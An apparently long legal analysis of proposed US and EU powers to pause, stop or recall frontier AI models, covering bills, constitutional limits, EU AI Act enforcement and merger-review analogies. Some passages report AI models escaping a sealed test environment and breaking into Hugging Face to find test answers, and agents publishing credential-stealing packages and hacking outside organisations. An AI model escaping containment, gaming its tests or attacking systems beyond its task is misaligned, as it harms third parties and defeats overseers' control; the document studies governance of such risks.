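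Suppose the secretary shuts down Larkfield's model on 1 March and Larkfield's engineers finish repairing it on 1 June. Both deadlines have passed, and the bill contains no procedure for showing that the model is now safe, so Larkfield can only ask for the shutdown to be lifted. *D* in the earlier formula has no upper limit, so an official could demand almost any change to the model in return for turning it back on.

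### Models still in testing

Lieu has argued for the bill by citing an incident that it might not cover. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped a sealed test environment in July, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a large AI development platform, to look for the answers to its test. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

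The department could reply that the test ended when the model left the sealed environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But a company facing fines of $20 million a day would point out that the bill does not define "other structured testing", and that the model was still trying to pass a test when it broke into Hugging Face.

Some exclusion is justified because safety researchers try to provoke deception and sabotage in the laboratory, and companies might look less hard for such behaviour if every instance they found counted as an incident. A better-drafted exclusion would cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

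It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. A company is covered if it makes "such technology" available to others and earned enough from it last year. Read strictly, this would exclude an unreleased model, but it would also exclude a model released this year because it earned nothing last year, which the drafters can hardly have intended. A court might therefore decide that a company with one successful product is covered for all its large models, including unreleased ones. A start-up that had trained a frontier model but sold nothing would not be covered under either reading.

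These gaps matter for slowing development because a company's most capable model is often unreleased. The actions listed in the bill all apply to systems that are already running, and none of them stops a training run, so the power as drafted mostly covers products.

### A pause until a new department is ready

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want to stop the training. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

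The House bill defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that amount, so the pause would apply to every current frontier model and many less capable ones. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released, though companies could apparently keep selling those that were.

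The ban on modification could also hinder safety work. A company that found a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale could not retrain the model to fix it, unless the law made an exception. The company could probably still add a separate filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because a small classifier takes far less compute to train.

Congress would impose the pause on everyone above a numerical threshold that outsiders can estimate, so no official would decide when it begins, but officials would have discretion over when it ends. As The Standard describes the bill, the pause lasts until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has established the required rules. The president would nominate a secretary, the Senate would vote on the nominee, Congress would provide the money, and the secretary would hire the staff and write the rules. Any of them could prolong the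 pause by doing nothing. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, Republican senators refused to confirm any director until Congress changed the bureau's structure, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. A Senate majority that supported the AI pause could extend it in much the same way. The president could also shorten the pause by declaring a small department fully staffed and issuing minimal rules.

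If a company persuaded a court to strike down the department's rules, the condition for ending the pause might no longer be met, and training would have to stop again. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to put up with rules they believed were unlawful.

In March, Sanders had proposed a moratorium that only lawmakers could end. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until legislation is enacted to safeguard the public from the dangers of AI. No agency head could therefore trade an early end to the moratorium for a favour. But Congress might take years to agree on such legislation, and the moratorium would continue in the meantime.

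In a summary released before they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, listed what the new department would do. It would:

- review models under its new rules for development and deployment
- monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their existence
- supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks
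- supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

The department could also adjust the compute threshold each year. Model review could easily become licensing, and officials who decide which capabilities a company must remove are directing development, even if their choices are sensible. To supervise a model's destruction, officials would need to know where every copy of the weights was, but they would not need to keep one. The bill would begin with a delay that leaves officials little to decide, then create a permanent agency with broad discretion.

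The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The Standard gives a narrower wording from the bill, which requires the AI to surpass people across most fields. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, while others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. For companies, the summary proposes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm.

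Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original backers, said a pause should be at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1".

### Audits, with a stop order in reserve

The other July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), relies mainly on audits and disclosure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the bill, H.R. 9925, which went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill.

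A company's duties would increase with its spending and revenue. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and taken in more than $50 million would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. A company with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by Commerce. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including safeguards for models used only internally.

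Supporters of this approach can point to the June dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, when nobody neutral had examined the evidence. A verifier with access to the company's records, staff and systems could have given Commerce an informed opinion before it acted. An audit can also proceed while Larkfield trains its model, so it is far less disruptive than a stop. The company still does the engineering. After the verifier recommends corrective action, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. The government licenses the inspectors without needing a copy of any model. The sponsors also want one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, rather than rules that vary by state (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

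The bill's weakness is that an audit does not slow AI development. A company could reject a verifier's recommendation without being fined for that alone, though it would have to publish the critical report with sensitive details removed. The company would also choose and pay its verifier. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that is too close to the industry, but a verifier that loses a client for being strict may not find another client.

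The bill includes an emergency stop order that is broader than the one in the Kill Switch Act. Under section 8, the commerce secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an escape from control. The bill defines "imminent" broadly, as a "present or impending" risk, so a model that presents a risk today of a disaster in five years might qualify.

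The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at most. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order can last 90 days. The secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for ending it. If Larkfield repaired its model, it could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

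These limits would reduce an official's bargaining power but not remove it. The first two orders together could last 135 days, costing Larkfield $405 million at $3 million a day. Courts could not review the provisional order for up to 45 of those days, except on a claim that the section itself or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the FRONTIER Act could end before a judge had reviewed the evidence for it.

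The secretary could also limit an order to particular people or purposes, or make it depend on whether a model has "specified safeguards". Section 8 would therefore let the secretary directly order both results of the June dispute: a list of approved users for Mythos 5 and a new classifier for Fable 5. Such orders would be more open than negotiating behind a general ban, and a judge could eventually review them, but the secretary would have power over how a company protects its model and who may use it.

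Two other provisions would restrain the government more firmly. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so they could not extend their authority to smaller companies. Section 8 would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not repeat its June order on that ground, but it might try to cite another, such as the diversion of technology to a foreign military.

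The bill may be different next year. Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### How much Congress may leave to an official

A company challenging any of these laws would probably argue first that Congress had given an agency too much of its power. When Congress delegates a decision to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. The Supreme Court last struck down a law on that ground in 1935.

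The Supreme Court considered delegation again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect money from telephone companies and use it to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, but had not fixed the amount. Six justices upheld the arrangement without requiring a numerical cap, because the statute made clear the policy the commission had to pursue and the limits on its power. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented and would limit delegation more strictly.

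An older case, *Touby v. United States* (1991), is closer to an AI stop order. The Court unanimously upheld a law that let the attorney general ban a new drug for up to a year, with a possible six-month extension, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". People who made the drug during the ban could go to prison. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has a similar structure, with a defined danger, a short period and written reasons.

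The Sanders bill would probably survive this challenge too, since Congress itself would impose the pause and choose the starting threshold. It would be more vulnerable if it only told the department to write rules that make AI safe, without listing the dangers the rules must address. In *Consumers' Research* the Court also accepted the commission's use of a private company to run the fund, because the company only advised the commission, which made the decisions. The FRONTIER Act gives its private verifiers a similar role. Because all three bills name the technology and the power they grant over it, the major questions doctrine would be much less useful to a challenger.

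### Whether a training run is speech

The outcome of a free-speech challenge is harder to predict. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs, is unconstitutional. The government would reply that training a model is not speech.

Judges have already dealt with a version of this question for ordinary software. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had a free-speech right to publish the source code of an encryption program, and that the export licence he needed was a prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its rules first. In 2001 the appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The ban was aimed at what the program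 did, which Congress has more freedom to regulate than what a program expresses.

Model weights look less like speech than source code does, because a programmer can learn an idea from reading source code, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. Developers can answer that their deliberate choices about what a model will and will not say are expressive, even if the weights are not. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as expression, though Justice Barrett doubted that this would hold if the company left those choices to an AI. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech.

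A training run is a long calculation in a data centre, with no audience, so a company's best argument is that the government may not get around the First Amendment by banning the tools that people use to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by large newspapers. Larkfield would argue that its chips are like the ink. But Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a pause on large training runs would apply equally to a chatbot and a model that designs proteins.

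If a court did treat training as speech, the result would depend largely on what triggers the restriction. A compute threshold applies regardless of a model's output, so judges would probably ask whether the law serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied that test in January 2025 when it unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States. The government would find it much harder to defend an order telling Larkfield to remove virology papers from its training data than one delaying training based on compute, because officials would be choosing which ideas the model could learn.

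The Sanders bill could still have trouble meeting the requirement not to restrict too much. For over three years, companies have sold models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the government would have to explain why it needed to stop all new ones, including those with no dangerous capability. It might answer that nobody can tell before training which models will be dangerous. That argument is serious, but it better supports a pause long enough to develop tests than one with no end date.

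The main precedent on timing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre manager, showed one without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the law did not ensure a quick court decision. In the only earlier case that showed how long an appeal took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six. The Court held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, that a judge must then rule promptly, and that the censor must prove the film is unprotected.

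Neither stop-order bill would meet that standard, because both require the company to sue. The FRONTIER Act also keeps most challenges out of court for up to 45 days. The Kill Switch Act lets the company go to court sooner but sets no deadline for the judge. The government would argue that *Freedman* does not apply, because the Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit system that ignores the content of speech does not need these safeguards. That argument would probably succeed for a model that broke into computer networks by itself. It is weaker for a model that gives users dangerous information about weapons, another of the FRONTIER Act's triggers, because the order would depend on what the model told people.

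### Hearings and clear warnings

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing. Congress can pause a whole industry without giving each company a hearing. In 1915 the Supreme Court rejected a Denver property owner's demand for a hearing when the state raised the valuation of all property in the city, because when a rule affects a great many people, they must seek their remedy through politics. An order against one company usually does require notice and a hearing, so the bills need to include procedures for such orders.

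In an emergency, the hearing can come after the order. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately close a mine that endangered the public, noting that the operator could request temporary relief and get an answer within five days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed regulators up to 90 days to hear and decide the case of a bank president they had suspended after his indictment. The FRONTIER Act's 30 days compare well with that. The Kill Switch Act also promises an answer within five days, but it lets silence count as the answer, and a company that gets no reasons and no hearing can fairly claim that nobody considered its case.

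Due process also requires a criminal law to tell people what it forbids. The superintelligence ban is the most open to challenge of the three bills on this ground, because it combines long prison terms with a disputable definition. A researcher could not easily know whether a new model would match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or whether somebody could easily modify it to do so. Some people would argue that models already on sale qualify. The prison terms require recklessness, which helps because a researcher who took reasonable care would have a defence. The department could help more by publishing a test, if the crime were to train a model after failing it.

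### Who would pay for a pause

The government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and a company with billions of dollars of idle chips might argue that a pause had taken them. The leading case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how much development the lake could withstand. Landowners argued that a complete ban on using their land, however short, was automatically a taking.

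The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. The majority reasoned that the land would recover its value when the ban ended, and that planners who had to pay for every delay would rush their decisions or give up on planning. It said courts should instead consider how much money the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of action the government took. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

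The Sanders pause, like the one at Lake Tahoe, is meant to stop development while officials write rules. AI companies would start from a weaker position than the landowners did, because they could keep using their chips to run existing models, and because the Court has said that owners of commercial goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. But land is still usable after a pause, whereas a frontier model would be nearly obsolete after 32 months, the length of the Tahoe pause, because competitors abroad would keep improving theirs.

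Seizing the model would cost the government much more. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that officials who made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop had to pay for it, even though the programme was meant to support raisin prices. If the government seized Larkfield's weights, Larkfield would have a strong claim to their value. The government might not have to pay for destroying a dangerous model, since in 1928 the Court let Virginia cut down privately owned cedar trees without compensation to protect nearby apple orchards from disease. A successful takings claim usually leads to payment and does not stop the law, so the pause would probably stay in place and taxpayers would pay the compensation.

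### A bill that would be easier to defend

A drafter could make a pause easier to defend in court by combining parts of the three bills. The Sanders bill has the best trigger for free-speech purposes because its compute threshold applies to every company, regardless of the content of a model's output. The drafter could add the FRONTIER Act's written findings, stated conditions for release and requirement of new evidence at each renewal, along with the Kill Switch Act's right to go to court at once. The law should also end the pause on a fixed date unless Congress votes to extend it. In view of *Tahoe-Sierra*, that date should preferably be within a year. When the government issues an order against a single company, it should have to go to a judge within days and prove its case.

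Most of these features also reduce an official's power to bargain, but one legal argument supports giving officials more of it. A judge who thinks a restriction goes too far will ask whether the government could have achieved its purpose with a milder measure than a complete stop, such as filtering certain requests or limiting who may use the model. A careful government lawyer will therefore want the secretary to have those options, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides. Each gives the secretary a say in how the model works or whom it serves. A short pause with a fixed end is easier to defend without these options, because the company can be confident of getting its whole model back.

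## The European Commission's power over AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, tell the company to make it safer, and have it withdrawn from the market in all 27 member states. Its AI Office does this work, and the unit that uses these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

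### From a request for documents to a recall

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a company for documents and information. Each request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A request does not delay or direct the company's work, though officials learn a good deal from the answers.

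If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale danger from the abilities of the most capable models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the Commission's procedural rules, allows officials to ask for source code, model weights and every kind of access that the company gives its own employees. They can also require the company to switch off logs of what they do with the model, which keeps it from learning how they test the model, but also whether one of them copied the weights. The Act requires officials to protect the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it, so an evaluation gives them access to the model, and perhaps temporary possession of it, but no say in who uses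 it.

Article 93 lets the Commission change what happens to the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three things that it may request. A company may have to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover technical documentation, copyright, a summary of the training data and a representative in the EU
- reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk
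- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A request for risk mitigation is direction in the full sense, while a compliance request is a milder form because it mostly concerns paperwork. The Act does not list the possible measures, so the Commission could ask for a filter, more testing or a change to the model. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested restricting a model's internet access until the company fixes its safety problems.

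Withdrawal and recall are closer to delay, because the Commission stops the sale of a product without choosing what replaces it. But Article 93 sets no end date, so a withdrawal could be permanent. The Commission could also restrict Larkfield to selling its model only to hospitals, and officials would then be choosing the model's users.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request a new filter, but Article 93 does not expressly require one before a recall, which is far more drastic. A court would probably expect good evidence for a recall anyway.

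Article 93 uses the word "request", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to breaches of the Act's other duties for these models, to false answers and to refusals of access (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Larkfield negotiates with Brussels

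Suppose Larkfield starts selling its model in Europe on 1 June and earns $1 million a day there. In August the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Commission, warns that the model can take over the control software of power stations. On 1 September the AI Office requests Larkfield's test results under Article 91, due in three weeks. The results are inconclusive, so the Commission uses Article 92 to obtain a version without safeguards. Its experts spend October trying to attack a simulated power station with that version, and they succeed.

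Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold formal talks with the company, called a structured dialogue. Larkfield offers to block requests about industrial control systems and to sell an unblocked version only to electricity companies. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The model stays on sale under these restrictions.

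If the talks fail, the Commission can ask Larkfield to stop selling the model in the EU. It must first give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the danger is too urgent. If Larkfield ignores the request, the Commission can send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. With worldwide turnover of $20 billion, Larkfield could then face a fine of $600 million.

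In an emergency, the Commission may keep a model off the market under its procedural rules before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The rules do not limit how long such an order lasts.

Larkfield therefore has a strong reason to settle. A year out of the European market would cost it $365 million and a filter would cost $20 million, so it might agree to install the filter even if the Commission's evidence were weaker than in this example.

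A settlement can also require more of a company than the Commission could order. In 2006 the diamond company De Beers, facing an EU competition case, promised to stop buying rough diamonds from its Russian rival Alrosa. Alrosa argued that the Commission had accepted more than the case required. In 2010 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, sided with the Commission, holding that a company that offers commitments knowingly accepts that they may go beyond what the Commission could impose. The AI Act uses very similar language about binding commitments, so judges may well apply the same reasoning. An AI company would then be unlikely to succeed in challenging a promise it had made so that its product could stay on sale.

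The AI Office says it prefers "constructive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Dialogue is quicker than litigation, and the company that built a model knows it best.

### Models on the market, and models outside it

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Making a model available there means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. Larkfield could avoid most of these duties by never supplying its models in Europe. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) guidance, but today's frontier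 models came out after that date.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it still covers testing under real-world conditions. It also excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the Act's preamble to explain that a model used only for research and prototyping falls outside the definition until a company markets it, after which the company has to comply.

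According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, it is uncertain whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only for its own work, though there are arguments for a broader reading. The Act's preamble treats a model as marketed if it is essential to a product that the company sells, but generally not if it only supports internal processes. If Larkfield used its best model in California to design the next one, it could argue that the Commission had no authority.

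The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Because the use must be exclusive, a public chatbot stays under the Commission's authority even if the company sells a copy to an army. A version built only for a defence ministry would be exempt, however capable it was.

The Commission may know about a model before it goes on sale, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. The Sanders bill would ban training at the same threshold. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risks, so the company must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Larkfield would know the size of its March training run from its chip bookings, so it would probably have to notify the Commission before training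 began.

The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. It can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risks, so it could bring more companies under the stricter duties without a new law.

### Whether the Commission could stop a training run

The Commission can reasonably argue that its authority begins before a model is finished. It told Soares that a company's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If Larkfield has to control those risks during training, then a pause could be one of the mitigation measures that Article 93 permits. Advance notice of a dangerous run would also serve little purpose if officials could not intervene.

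Most large developers have accepted something similar in the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for complying with the Act. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue developing it or deploy it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not. If a signatory kept training a model after its own tests showed an unacceptable risk, the Commission could cite that commitment against it.

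However, the Act excludes development activity, which seems to include training a model that is not yet on the market. Withdrawal, recall and restriction all concern the supply of a product, and nobody supplies a product during a training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. A Commission official has said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

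LawAI describes a way to reconcile the two positions. Some legal scholars think that a model intended for Europe must comply from the start of its development, but that the Commission cannot enforce the rules until the model launches. If that is right, the Commission could later fine Larkfield for ignoring a risk in March, but could not order it to stop in March.

This seems the best reading for an entirely new model. The Commission has a stronger case when Larkfield retrains a model it already sells in Europe. The Commission's guidelines treat the later version as the same model, and an evaluation of the existing product could support a mitigation request. In practice, the Commission could also warn Larkfield during training that it was likely to block the finished model. Larkfield would then have to decide whether to continue, knowing it might not be able to sell the model in a market of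 about 450 million people. It might well continue, since it could still sell the model in America and use it for research.

The July break-in at Hugging Face also tests whether the Act covers unreleased models. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement gives the Commission a natural reason to demand a report covering both models. If only unreleased models had been involved, the Commission would have had to rely on the official's broader theory that an escape with effects in Europe brings the Act into force. That theory serves the Act's purpose, but breaking into a company's servers is hard to describe as placing a product on the market. The rule on real-world testing does not help much either, since it covers planned trials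 and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sealed environment.

Restricting one model also does not affect the company's other work. Pandit pointed out that a company can shut down the model that caused an incident and continue with another.

### Europe's authority over its internal market

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between member states. For example, if France banned a model that Germany allowed, a company could not sell the same product in both countries. A common rule prevents this. The EU has no general power to make AI safe, but the treaty requires proposals under Article 114 to aim for a high level of health and safety protection.

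The Court of Justice has enforced the limits of Article 114. In 2000 it annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising. The ban covered advertising on ashtrays and parasols in cafés, which the Court found did nothing to help trade between member states. The AI Act's power to withdraw a model from sale is well within Article 114. The EU would find it much harder to justify a law that stopped a company from training a model in Texas if nobody would sell that model in Europe. It might have a better case for regulating training in European data centres, especially if some member states had begun to ban such training.

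A more recent case suggests how to write a delay power on this legal basis. In 2014 the Court upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when the practice threatened financial stability. The judges stressed the detailed conditions on that power. Any ban also expired after three months unless the regulator renewed it. Article 93 of the AI Act contains no such expiry, so a restricted company has to persuade officials to let it return to the market.

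The Commission's emergency power may be open to legal challenge. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Act authorises it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission used that authority, and a similar one for evaluations, to write the procedural rules that allow interim orders. A company could argue that a power to keep its model off the market is more than a procedural detail, and that only the legislators could create it. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the rules only explain how to do so urgently. That answer is weaker if the Commission uses the emergency route to avoid the hearing that normally comes first.

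### Proportionality and the courts

Any measure against a model must also be proportionate. The Court of Justice set out the usual test in 1990, when it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and not cause harm that is excessive compared with its aim. If a filter would remove the danger from Larkfield's model, the Commission should not withdraw the model. As in American free-speech law, a rule meant to protect the company therefore pushes officials away from delaying its model and towards telling the company how to change it.

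The Commission can act before a risk is certain. In March 1996 it banned exports of British beef because of fears that "mad cow disease" could infect people. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban two years later, ruling that officials may act before the seriousness of a health risk is fully apparent. The ban was meant as an emergency measure, but beef exports from Great Britain did not resume until August 1999. To get the ban lifted, the British government had to agree to a programme that included slaughtering more cattle and keeping better records of their movements, which gave the Commission a say in how Britain ran its farms.

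A company can ask the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul a Commission measure, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They usually defer more to the Commission on difficult scientific questions, such as whether a model is dangerous. The process is slow. After the Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, the General Court took until November 2021 to rule and the Court of Justice until September 2024.

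A judge can suspend an order while the case continues, but the company has to show urgency, which usually means serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales rarely count, because the company can claim the money later. Larkfield might argue that a model loses its whole value within months, but it would have to convince a judge that money could not make up for the loss.

### The powers in use, August to December 2026

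The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, in letters titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably closer to the events, since his firm represents AI companies in the EU. One set asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

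The Commission began to talk about stronger measures in September. On the 11th its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

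The Commission's requests depend on companies reporting what goes wrong. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and it may not have been legally required to. The Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property, and LawAI notes that property appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but they do not bind companies or courts. A future stop order could have the same problem if it relied on duties that the Commission had expanded through guidance.

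Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission was then only asking for information and had found no breach. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents they had had and which took place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said information requests always come first but investigations were possible. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a binding commitment or a restriction on any general-purpose model under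 the Act.

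## Waiting periods in merger review and drug trials

The European Commission has had its powers over AI models for only four months, which is too short to show what companies will give up when officials can hold back their products. Two American powers have much longer records. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 30 days' notice before they test a new drug on people. In both cases, the company may go ahead if officials do nothing.

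### Thirty days before a merger

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report most large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before completing them. According to the agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies used to complete harmful mergers before officials had time to study them, and judges were often unwilling to undo an illegal merger afterwards. Two companies are hard to separate once they have combined their staff and closed duplicate factories, and a frontier model is even harder to recall once its weights are on the internet.

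After filing, the companies usually wait 30 days. If officials want to know more, they issue a second request, a demand for documents and data that can take months to answer. The wait then lasts until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. To stop the merger at that point, officials must persuade a federal judge to block it.

During the waiting period in merger review, each company must keep running its own business or risk a penalty of up to $53,088 a day. In January 2025 the FTC sued three oil companies because the buyers had taken over much of the target's daily operations before the wait ended, and the three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million. Amodei's proposed waiting period for frontier models would need a similar rule about what developers may do before it ends. For example, Congress would have to decide whether engineers could use the new model to fix a bug in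 the software that will train its successor.

Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025. Officials could have issued a second request in 1,944 of them and did so in 41, or 2.1%. Nearly all the other companies were free to merge within about a month.

For those 41, the wait can be much longer than the waiting periods in the Act. Companies often withdraw their filing and submit it again, which gives officials another 30 days, or sign an agreement not to merge for some time after answering the second request. They do this because officials who run out of time may sue as a precaution. In recent years a full investigation has typically taken around a year, though the law firm Akin's *Agency Time Report Volume 6* (2026) found that reviews were getting shorter.

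Officials can also end the first wait early. They granted 861 of 1,133 requests to do so in fiscal 2020, none of 780 in 2023 and 265 of 911 in 2025. They stopped and later resumed granting requests, though Congress did not change the rule on early release in those years.

### What merging companies give up

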